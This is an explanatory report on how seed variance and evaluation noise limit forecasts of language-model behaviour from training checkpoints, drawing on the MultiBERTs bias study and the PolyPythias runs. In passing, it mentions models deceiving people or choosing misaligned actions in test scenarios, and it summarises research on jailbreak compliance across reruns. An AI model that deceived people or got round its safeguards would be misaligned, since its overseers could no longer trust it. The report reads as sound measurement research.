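# Random-seed variance and evaluation noise in forecasts of a language model's behaviour from its training checkpoints

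## What is being forecast, and the kinds of randomness involved

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that start at random values. Training adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text and shifts the parameters a little to reduce the error. Most of the computation goes into pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of general text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A shorter stage called post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

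Developers save a model's parameters many times during training. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that anyone with a copy can load, prompt and score. The Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released for studying training, come with 154 checkpoints per run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers saved one before training began, ten at widening intervals up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

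The recipe is everything about training that people choose on purpose: the architecture, the data, the length of training and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). A training run carries out a recipe once, from initial parameters to final model. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial parameters and the order of the data. Repeating a recipe produces a new run even if the seed is the same, because the hardware adds some randomness that no seed controls.

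### Why forecast from checkpoints

A safety team may want to know how often the finished model will refuse harmful requests, how far its answers will follow social stereotypes, or whether it will deceive people in test scenarios. The team can wait and test the final model, or it can test checkpoints as they appear and extrapolate. A developer who sees a bad tendency a third of the way through training can still change the data or stop the run, rather than discovering the problem after paying for all of it.

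There is some reason to think that pretraining checkpoints hold relevant information. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data cut the rate at which a model chose misaligned actions in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted through post-training. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models, and the team could not afford to repeat any run with other seeds. A gap of 36 points is probably too wide to come from chance alone, but nobody measured how much the results vary between seeds. People who forecast from checkpoints usually have the same problem, because they have only one run to work from.

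The harm done by a wrong forecast depends on whether it is a miss or a false alarm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, recount the argument for the memorisation of training text. After a miss, the developer trains a full model that leaks the memorised passage, whereas a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run, so the forecaster should put catching every real case ahead of avoiding false alarms. The argument is weaker when the checkpoints come from the expensive run itself, since stopping that run over a chance fluctuation is costly too. Barez and colleagues also caution that in nearly all demonstrations of early warning from a model's internals, researchers already knew how the run had ended and went back through the old checkpoints for signs of it.

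### Same-run and new-run forecasts

A same-run forecast predicts the final behaviour of the run whose checkpoints the team measured. A new-run forecast uses the checkpoints of one run to predict a different run of the same recipe, for instance when a laboratory tests a pilot run and then trains the model it plans to release. People often make new-run forecasts without noticing, by measuring one model and drawing a conclusion about the data or method that produced it.

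*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) gives a clear example of a same-run forecast, used to decide which of a population of image models to keep partway through training. In two populations with varied recipes, current accuracy was a poor guide to final accuracy. Ranking the models by forecast final accuracy instead of current accuracy cut the average gap between the best model kept and the best available from 0.064 to 0.0017, and most of that gain came from using the shape of each model's learning curve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) makes a forecast loosely related to the new-run kind. It uses a checkpoint from another family of runs to predict which individual problems a new post-training run would improve. The predictions were useful but far from exact, with a median correlation between predicted and actual gains of 0.50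 for one base model and 0.33 for another.

In a same-run forecast, the checkpoints already reflect the seed's effect on the early part of the run. The remaining uncertainty comes from fluctuation in the scores along the run and from any random events still to come. A new-run forecast has both of these sources of uncertainty and a third, because the two runs will differ from their opening steps onward.

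How much chance can still affect the outcome depends on how far training has gone. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied partly trained networks, slightly changed the parameters of one copy, and trained both copies further with identical data and randomness. Early in training, changing a single parameter was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same change later in training had no such effect, though larger changes could still separate the copies. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier for 500 passes over its data and held every source of randomness fixed for an initial stretch. When they introduced randomness after 50 passes, final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start, and the variation shrank only gradually as they delayed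 it further. The two studies measure different things, since two networks can reach different solutions and have the same accuracy. Both also worked at small scale, and neither followed the pretraining of a large language model. But they suggest that a same-run forecast from a very early checkpoint is hardly more reliable than a new-run forecast, and that its advantage grows as training nears its end.

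### A model with four terms

A simple model keeps the sources of uncertainty apart. For run r at training step t:

observed score(r, t) = trend(t) + offset(r) + checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise(r, t) + measurement noise(r, t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs of some recipe refuse 72% of harmful prompts on average at a certain step. This run's usual level is 1.5 points above that average, the checkpoint is 0.5 points below the run's usual level, and the test overstates the checkpoint's refusal rate by 2 points. The team records 75% and cannot tell how much each of the four parts contributed.

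The trend is the average score that many runs of the recipe would reach at a given step. It need not be smooth. Barez and colleagues describe how the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text appears abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in one set of models. Planned changes during training also affect the trend. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has not yet benefited from this. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run scored consistently below models that had completed a full run of just 20 or 40 billion tokens. Post-training changes the trend more sharply. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a recipe meant to instil a desired character in the model scored 52.1% on a test of values at the end of pretraining, against 49.3%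 for an ordinary recipe, a difference that chance could easily explain. After post-training the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. A forecaster extrapolating from the pretraining checkpoints alone would have expected the two recipes to end up almost level.

The offset is the distance between this run and the trend, and between-run variance is the variance of that offset across runs. Treating the offset as constant is a simplification, because runs can drift apart as training goes on and an outlier run can suddenly diverge from the others. A constant offset therefore fits best over the later part of training.

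Offsets come from the initial parameters, the order of the data and the hardware. Hardware matters because a graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel and rounds each intermediate result, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which can change from one execution to the next. Summers and Dinneen measured an effect of 0.003% on a single operation in one test. They then trained 100 image classifiers for each source of randomness, varying that source alone. The standard deviation of final accuracy (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 0.23 percentage points for initial parameters, 0.25 for data order, 0.22 for the low-level software library and 0.26 for all sources together. Any one source produced nearly the whole spread, so their effects did not add up. Even changing one parameter by the smallest amount the computer can represent had about the same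 effect.

Language models show something similar, at least on one safety-relevant measure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) reran the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model twice from its original seed. They compared how often models built on each run complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. On individual prompts, the repeats agreed with the original only slightly better than runs from different seeds agreed with each other, so recording the seed, though good practice, does not make a large run repeatable.

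Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the fluctuation of a score between neighbouring checkpoints that is not part of a lasting trend. Each training step fits the model a little more closely to the latest batch, and its answers to questions on which it is undecided can flip from right to wrong and back. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) observed a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. Using one of those checkpoints to represent the run could give a score that is off by a good part of that range.

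The offset is present in every score of the measured run, so it does not affect a same-run forecast as long as it stays constant. A new-run forecast is affected by two offsets, because the first run's offset distorts the estimate of the trend and the new run has its own. Testing more checkpoints of the first run does not help, since they all share one offset. Estimating how widely offsets vary requires repeated runs, such as the suites that several research groups have trained with many seeds.

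### Measurement noise and the standard error

Measurement noise is the variation in the score of one fixed checkpoint. Its most familiar source is the limited number of test questions. If a test has n independent questions, each scored right or wrong, and the model gets a proportion p right, then the binomial standard error of the score is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

A refusal rate of 75% on 440 prompts has a standard error of sqrt(0.75 × 0.25/440), or about 2.1 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 71% to 79%.

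The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he accounted for the grouping. Safety tests also contain groups of related prompts. One set of 1,212 jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues used combines 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. Because requests and templates recur, the set carries less information than 1,212 unrelated prompts would.

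The size of the error also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, according to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting. The binomial formula is about the wider population. When a team gives every checkpoint the same 440 prompts, an unluckily hard selection lowers all the scores together, so its effect mostly cancels out when the checkpoints are compared. The random movement from one checkpoint to the next can therefore be smaller than 2.1 points would suggest, but a claim about prompts outside the set still carries the full error.

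A model that picks its words at random may also answer the same question differently each time. Miller splits the variance of a score into the part that comes from which questions are in the test and the part that comes from sampling the answers:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question)/n

Asking each question K times divides the second part by K and doesn't change the first. In his example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Asking every question twice therefore removes a third of the total variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds.

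Some evaluators try to remove this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread of difficulty, a model at zero temperature would in principle get each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged, but repeating questions no longer reduces it. Zero temperature also doesn't make a model fully repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) lists rounding, hardware and batch size among the causes of remaining variation. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, varied by about 0.5% to 0.6% of its average when batch size, numerical precision or type of graphics processor changed.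 Shuffling the order of the answer options moved it by 0.75%.

The remaining source of randomness is the grader. Many safety tests use a second AI model to judge whether an answer counts as a refusal, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the same judge can return different verdicts on identical inputs. A grader can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the automatic judge put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, but an audit of its labels lowered it to 0.278. Even an error this large has little effect on a forecast of change if it is the same at every checkpoint. But if the wording of refusals changes during training, a judge that detects one style and misses another will produce a false trend.

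Adding questions reduces only measurement noise, and it does not remove any consistent grader error. A million prompts would measure one checkpoint's refusal rate almost perfectly, but the rate could still differ at another checkpoint or in another run. Averaging several neighbouring checkpoints reduces the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise, but estimating the size of the offsets between runs requires more runs.

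*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) of a model, with only the seed changed. The error from having only 1,000 test questions was ±3.4 points, and the spread between seeds was roughly twice as large. If the spread is ±6.8 points, the two combine to about ±7.6, and a test ten times as long would reduce that only to ±6.9. These figures come from fine-tuning and a test of ability, and the ratio may well be different for pretraining or for refusal.

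## Accuracy and gender bias across the 25 MultiBERTs runs

Google researchers repeated the whole pretraining of BERT, the company's 2018 language model, with 25 different seeds. BERT is an encoder. During pretraining it processes whole passages with some words hidden and learns to fill them in, rather than continuing a text as a chatbot does. To use BERT for a task, developers usually add a classifier, a small network that turns BERT's internal representation of a sentence into a decision. They then fine-tune the classifier, and often BERT itself, on examples of the task.

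### Earlier reports of seed-dependent behaviour

Before anyone repeated the pretraining on this scale, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) repeated only the fine-tuning, training one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. All 100 models had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI pairs not used in training.

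McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which includes many sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object like this ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 models, with an average of 19%.

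The MNLI scores were so close partly because the models answered most of the questions alike. All 100 were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526. On the other 28%, a model that got some pairs wrong usually got others right, so the total varied little between models. Errors on the swapped pairs probably do not balance out like this because those pairs all have the same structure, and a tendency to match words affects nearly all of them at once.

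McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well, and that the random choices decide which one a run reaches. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later showed that models that did well on HANS and models that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of good parameter settings with worse settings between them.

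In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on data like the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favours one over another. To test this on BERT, they pretrained a 340-million-parameter version five times, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times.

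The 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. D'Amour and colleagues also measured how closely each model's links between pronouns and occupations followed the real share of women in those occupations, and found correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. These correlations had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08, with a 95% interval of about −0.13 to 0.28), so picking the most accurate model would not have helped to pick a less biased one. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, which suggests that pretraining determined part of the bias.

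### The 25 models and the Winogender test

Five pretraining runs are too few to show how widely results vary between seeds. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25, all with the same recipe. Each run trained the 12-layer BERT-Base model for two million steps on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. For five of the runs, the team also released 28 intermediate checkpoints each, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 after that.

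The MultiBERTs case study examined gender bias using the Winogender sentences. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced them to test systems that match pronouns to people. Each sentence contains a worker, another person and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she knew it was too late", so "she" must be the paramedic. If the ending is changed to "she was already dead", "she" must be the passenger. Changing "she" to "he" or "they" does not change the right answer. The set has 720 sentences, covering 60 occupations, two sentence patterns, two ways of naming the other person and three pronouns. Ten people judged each sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 718.

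The bias score for an occupation is the percentage of female pronouns that the system links to the worker minus the percentage of male pronouns. The measure is the correlation between the 60 scores and the percentage of women in each occupation according to US employment statistics. A value of 0 means the scores have no linear relation to the real gender balance, and a value of 1 means they have a perfect positive linear relation to it.

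Sellam and colleagues kept each BERT model's parameters fixed and trained a two-layer classifier on top, using a standard collection of text with pronouns marked up. They trained the classifier five times per pretraining run, with a different seed each time. Accuracy on the 720 sentences was 62.6% ± 1.2% across the pretraining runs. The bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

### How a stable average can go with an unstable trait

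Two models can have the same accuracy on Winogender and quite different gender biases. Suppose there are eight sentences, four about a nurse and four about a mechanic. Each worker appears with "she" and with "he", and each combination has one version where the pronoun means the worker and one where it means the other person in the sentence. A model that relies only on the stereotype links "she" to the nurse and "he" to the mechanic, and otherwise chooses the other person. It gets four of the eight right. A model that always chooses the worker also gets four right. The first model has the most extreme possible bias scores (+100 for the nurse, −100 for the mechanic), and the second scores 0 for both.

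Real models lie between these extremes, but their accuracy still depends on how many errors they make, while the bias correlation depends on where those errors fall. Pretraining trains a model to guess hidden words. A model can do that about equally well whether it relies heavily or lightly on the association between "she" and "nurse", so two runs need not rely on it to the same degree.

Sellam and colleagues found the same effect when they compared how often two models gave the same answer to individual prompts. On MNLI, pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning agreed on 93.6% of questions, while pairs from different pretraining runs agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS questions where the word-matching shortcut fails, agreement was 88.3% within a pretraining run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on those questions varied by nearly 20 percentage points across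 pretraining seeds.

### Variation from the classifier and from pretraining

A spread of 0.1 to 0.7 could come from the added classifiers, since each one also starts from random parameters. Sellam and colleagues checked this in an appendix by averaging the five classifiers for each pretraining run, and the 25 averages came to 0.45 ± 0.11. To see how much the averages would vary if the pretraining run made no difference, they pooled all the classifiers and drew random sets of five. The averages of those sets came to 0.45 ± 0.05. Their variance is about a fifth as large (0.05² compared with 0.11²), so the classifiers explain at most about a fifth of the variation. This is an upper limit because the pool also contains differences between pretraining runs.

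They also trained 25 classifiers on each of five pretraining runs. Four of the five runs moved closer together, as one would expect if some of the earlier differences were classifier noise. Seed 1 stayed apart, with an average correlation of 0.571 against 0.368 for seed 0 (p = 0.009). This p-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because five runs form ten possible pairs and the researchers tested seed 1 after noticing that it stood out. Multiplying by ten, a crude but common correction, gives 0.09. The comparison of 0.11 with 0.05 uses all 25 runs and does not have this weakness.

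If the bias correlation has a standard deviation of 0.11 across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.11 × √2, or about 0.16. A forecast of the correlation in a new run, based on the value from the first run, would therefore need a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3, before allowing for other sources of error. The same calculation for accuracy gives about ±3.3 percentage points.

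### How the Multi-Bootstrap works

Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to put error bars on results like these. The ordinary bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average by resampling the data with replacement and recording how much the average changes. The Multi-Bootstrap resamples seeds and test items separately.

Suppose three runs of a recipe answer four test items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

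| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The average score is 0.583. The procedure for finding its uncertainty has four steps:

1. Draw three seeds from the three at random, with replacement. The draw might be A, B, B.
2. Draw four items from the four in the same way, for example 2, 2, 3, 4.
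3. Score every drawn seed on the drawn items and take the average. Seed A gets 0.75 and seed B gets 0 both times, so the average is 0.25.
4. Repeat, typically 1,000 times, and look at the spread of the averages.

Another redraw might give seeds C, A, C and items 1, 1, 2, 3, with an average of 0.917. The middle 95% of the redrawn averages serves as a confidence interval. Each redraw uses the same items for every seed, because a hard item tends to be hard for all the runs. Drawing new items for each seed would average out that effect.

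The standard error of the toy average can be calculated exactly. It is 0.14 if one redraws only the seeds or only the items, and 0.22 if one redraws both. An analyst who left out either source would report an interval about a third too narrow.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method gives the right spread as the numbers of seeds and items both grow large. Three seeds are far too few in practice, since one redraw in nine would consist of the same seed three times. With a single seed, the first step returns that seed every time. The method still produces an interval, but the interval reflects only the test items, not how another run would differ.

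When each pretraining run has several classifiers, as in the Winogender study, the method averages over them within each redraw. For the bias correlation, it redraws the 60 occupations, because the correlation is computed across occupations.

### Comparing recipes with and without matched seeds

The case study tested whether counterfactual data augmentation reduces bias. This treatment adds training sentences in which a program has randomly swapped "he" and "she", to weaken the link between pronouns and occupations. Sellam and colleagues pretrained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on such data and measured the bias again.

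The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, while accuracy barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.3%. These averages come from a different analysis than the 0.45 above. Each treated model started from one of the untreated models, which allowed a paired Multi-Bootstrap that draws the same seeds and occupations for both sets of models and computes the difference each time. The p-value, the fraction of redraws in which the treatment failed to lower the correlation, was 0.001.

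Correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 in untreated runs and from 0.0 to 0.4 in treated runs. A team that compared an untreated run at the low end with an unrelated treated run at the high end would have concluded that the treatment made bias worse. Comparing each run with its own continuation removes the part of that run's offset that persists through the extra training.

Sellam and colleagues also ran a paired test on five runs, comparing each at one million and two million training steps. The resampled average accuracies on MNLI overlapped heavily, but the later average was almost always higher, and the increase from 83.7% to 84.4% was significant (p < 0.001). They found no reliable change on two smaller tests of language understanding. A forecaster who follows one run can thus detect an improvement smaller than the differences between runs.

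The second comparison in the bias study was harder. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 entirely new models on the augmented data from the start, to see whether that worked better than adding it at the end. The bias correlation averaged 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the continued ones. Since the two groups had no seeds in common, the researchers drew seeds for each group independently while still using the same occupations for both. They also tried drawing only the seeds, or only the occupations:

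| What the analysis redraws | Difference in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Accounting for seed variance alone, the advantage of training from the start looks firmly established. Accounting for both seed variance and evaluation noise, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that a redraw would show no advantage, and most researchers would not count such a result as evidence of one. Sellam and colleagues conclude that ignoring either source of noise could make a researcher overconfident.

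The smaller p-values apply to narrower questions, so they are not exactly errors. Redrawing only the seeds estimates whether another 25 runs of each kind would show the same gap on the same 60 occupations. That may be the relevant question for a safety team that will always use the same test and only wants to predict a new run's score on it. Redrawing only the occupations estimates whether these 50 models would differ on other occupations. A general claim that one recipe produces less biased models requires redrawing both seeds and occupations.

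If the redrawn differences roughly follow a normal curve, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 for the seeds, 0.04 for the occupations and 0.06 for both. The choice of occupations therefore added more error than the seeds did with 25 runs on each side. With one run on each side, the seeds would add more, with a standard error of about 0.16 if both recipes vary as much as the untreated one. A team would then rank the two recipes in the wrong order about one time in three, even if the gap of 0.064 were real.

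### Limits of the evidence

BERT-Base is a small, old model that fills in hidden words. Unlike current chatbots, it has had no post-training and does not write answers for people to read. The 25 runs show that pretraining seeds can change a social bias without affecting accuracy, but they do not give a figure for how much a large model's refusal rate or answers about gender would vary across seeds.

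The test is also small, as each occupation's bias score is based on four sentences with a female pronoun and the four matching sentences with a male one. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.42 over 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.11, as large as the spread between seeds. The correlation measures how consistently a model's preferences follow the employment figures, not how strong they are, so a model with slight but consistent preferences could score higher than one with strong but erratic preferences.

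Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, found faults in the sentences. Of the 120 patterns, 89 use the pronoun as a subject ("he", "she"), 27 as a possessive and only four as an object ("him", "her"). Some paired sentences, which should differ only in the pronoun, differ in other ways too. On a corrected and enlarged set, every system they tested scored lower, by 10 points on average, and the measured bias could differ between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his". They did not test the MultiBERTs, so it is unclear whether the seeds that looked most biased on the old sentences would also look most biased on the new ones. Rudinger and colleagues had warned that their sentences can reveal a bias but cannot prove that a system has none.

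Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the large variance in bias scores across their own runs to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

Sellam and colleagues measured bias through an added classifier trained on a text collection that may contain gender associations of its own, so the score reflects both BERT and the classifier. D'Amour and colleagues have some evidence that the variation does not depend on the classifier. They scored their five pretrained models without one on StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped completions of a sentence. The overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard at the time, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. The five models also varied more in how often they preferred the stereotype than in how well they distinguished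 sensible completions from nonsense.

Neither team measured bias during training. Sellam and colleagues measured it only in finished models, although they had released 28 checkpoints from each of five runs. Their results do not show how early in pretraining a forecaster could have predicted that seed 1 would end up more biased than seed 0.

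## The fifty PolyPythias runs and how early their outcome can be predicted

Measuring how early a run's outcome can be predicted takes many runs of the same recipe, with checkpoints saved throughout each. Van der Wal and colleagues built such a collection from the Pythia models, which, unlike BERT, continue a text. They trained each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) nine more times with new seeds. Including the original runs, the collection has fifty runs, ten per size, with 154 checkpoints per run.

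Every run trains on the Pile, a collection of English documents totalling about 300 billion tokens, at roughly two million tokens per step. Changing the seed changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order, because the training program shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. The team also released a few runs at 160 million parameters that vary only the data or only the initial parameters. Its budget did not cover both many seeds and large models, so it chose many seeds.

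### Similar averages, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. No model did better than guessing on four of them. The other four were ARC Easy and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage). On these, larger models scored higher, and the ten runs of each size scored much alike, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters.

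Average accuracy rose most after step 1,000, but between steps 10,000 and 100,000 it fell at every model size except 410 million parameters, and the smallest models lost the most. Extrapolating from a small model's rising scores at step 10,000 would therefore have produced too high a forecast of its final score. Repeating the run with other seeds would not have revealed the error, because their scores were rising too.

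To see whether the runs also gave the same individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two models choose the same answer beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions and each picks the four options equally often. Unrelated models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance. If these two agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.5, and they choose different answers on 375 questions.

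Between seeds, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because at that stage all the models tend to choose the same wrong answer. A kappa of 0.5 is moderate agreement, but more than equal accuracy alone would produce. Two models that each got 60% of four-option questions right, with unrelated mistakes, would have a kappa of about 0.22. So the seeds overlap considerably in which questions they get right, but differ on a large minority.

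Agreement between each checkpoint and the final model of its own run reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then climbed until the end. At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a checkpoint matched its own final model about as well as two finished models from different seeds matched each other. At least on these tests, a checkpoint therefore becomes a better predictor of its final model's individual answers than a finished model from another seed only after that point. The same applies to a safety team predicting which prompts the finished model will refuse, although nobody has made this comparison for refusals in the PolyPythias.

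### When seeds converge and diverge

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, since two models can choose the same option with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that models assign to the next token. They used PolyPythias models of all five sizes, but only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and tested them on 4,662 tokens of text held back from training. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models p and q at one point in a text is

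KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. It is zero if the models assign identical probabilities. If one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and everything else 0.2, while another gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19, although both may well answer "Paris". Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and found four phases:

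| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens stay about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the preceding text, differently in each seed |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly | To use more distant context; predictions settle |

The models' prediction error fell steadily through all four phases, including between steps 256 and 2,000, when the runs grew less alike. Similarity among very early checkpoints is not evidence that the finished models will be similar, because at that stage the models have learned little more than word frequencies.

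Differently seeded runs of larger models converged again faster, while those of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions from different seeds became more similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for infrequent tokens they ended up further apart than before training. Refusals probably depend more on content words than on function words, which is some reason to expect seeds to differ on refusals too, but Fehlauer and colleagues tested only general text and grammar.

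The phases appeared again when the researchers tested grammatical judgements. In the MultiBERTs, they could see only the later divergence and the slow return, because the saved checkpoints begin at step 20,000. They note that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases and may have shaped them. Their sample includes seed 3, one of the two abnormal runs at 410 million parameters, which is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size. Including it would tend to understate how closely normal runs of the largest model agree.

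In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how closely the word probabilities of all the PolyPythias seeds and other models followed simple statistics such as word frequency and common short sequences. The seeds gave almost identical curves. This seems to contradict the result above, but both findings can hold because two models can follow word frequency equally closely and still differ in how they depart from it. The general course of learning is highly repeatable, but the particular predictions are much less so.

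### Unreliable bias tests or different models

Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias at checkpoints throughout training. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models learned grammatical gender agreement and, at the same time, abruptly developed a strong preference for male words such as "man" in simple template sentences. The scores also varied widely between seeds. The team attributes this variation to small tests with some poor items, but did not check this explanation.

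All ten seeds answered the same items, so a bad test cannot make their scores differ unless the models respond differently to those items. The dispute is over whether the differences would carry over to other items. Suppose a bias test consists of n two-option items, and two models give different answers on a fraction d of them. If each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of

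sqrt(d/n)

If kappa is 0.5 and answers are balanced, the two models disagree on a quarter of the items (d = 0.25). The typical gap between their scores is then 2.9 points on 300 items and 1.0 point on 2,400, even though neither model is more biased than the other.

A spread well above sqrt(d/n) would suggest that the seeds really differ in tendency and that their disagreements mostly go one way. Another check is to split the test in half and see whether the seeds that look most biased on one half also look most biased on the other. Van der Wal and colleagues report neither check.

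The MultiBERTs provide some evidence that the tests do not cause all the differences between runs, because their variation in bias came mostly from the pretraining runs, not from the added classifiers. But all the models were tested on the same 60 occupations, and the differences might not extend to others. The case for real differences is therefore stronger for BERT than for the PolyPythias, but incomplete for both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) cannot settle the question either. It found that scores for human-like reasoning biases varied somewhat more than MMLU accuracy across three fine-tuning seeds, and that averaging over seeds recovered the general pattern.

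The answer decides whether a forecaster of bias should spend effort on a longer and better test or on more runs.

### The two outlier runs

The two exceptions at 410 million parameters were seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's final accuracy on each of the four informative tests with the average for the ten seeds of the same size, and flagged runs more than two standard deviations away. Of the fifty runs, they flagged only these two, which were also the only ones with loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the error that training is meant to reduce.

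With only ten runs, the rule would miss two that failed to exactly the same extent, because each would lie two standard deviations below the average however badly it had failed. Here the same two seeds also stood out in the loss curves and the parameters, so their identification does not depend on the rule.

Accuracy dropped suddenly in both runs, but the statistics of their parameters had begun to differ from those of the other eight runs long before. This is the study's most important finding for forecasting, because it suggests that a developer could notice a failing run before its test scores decline.

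### How a training map works

Van der Wal and colleagues used a method from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. It condenses a run into a sequence of states, called a training map:

1. For every checkpoint, compute 14 statistics of the parameters, such as their average size and how much they vary. This takes no test questions.
2. Standardise each statistic across the ten seeds of a size.
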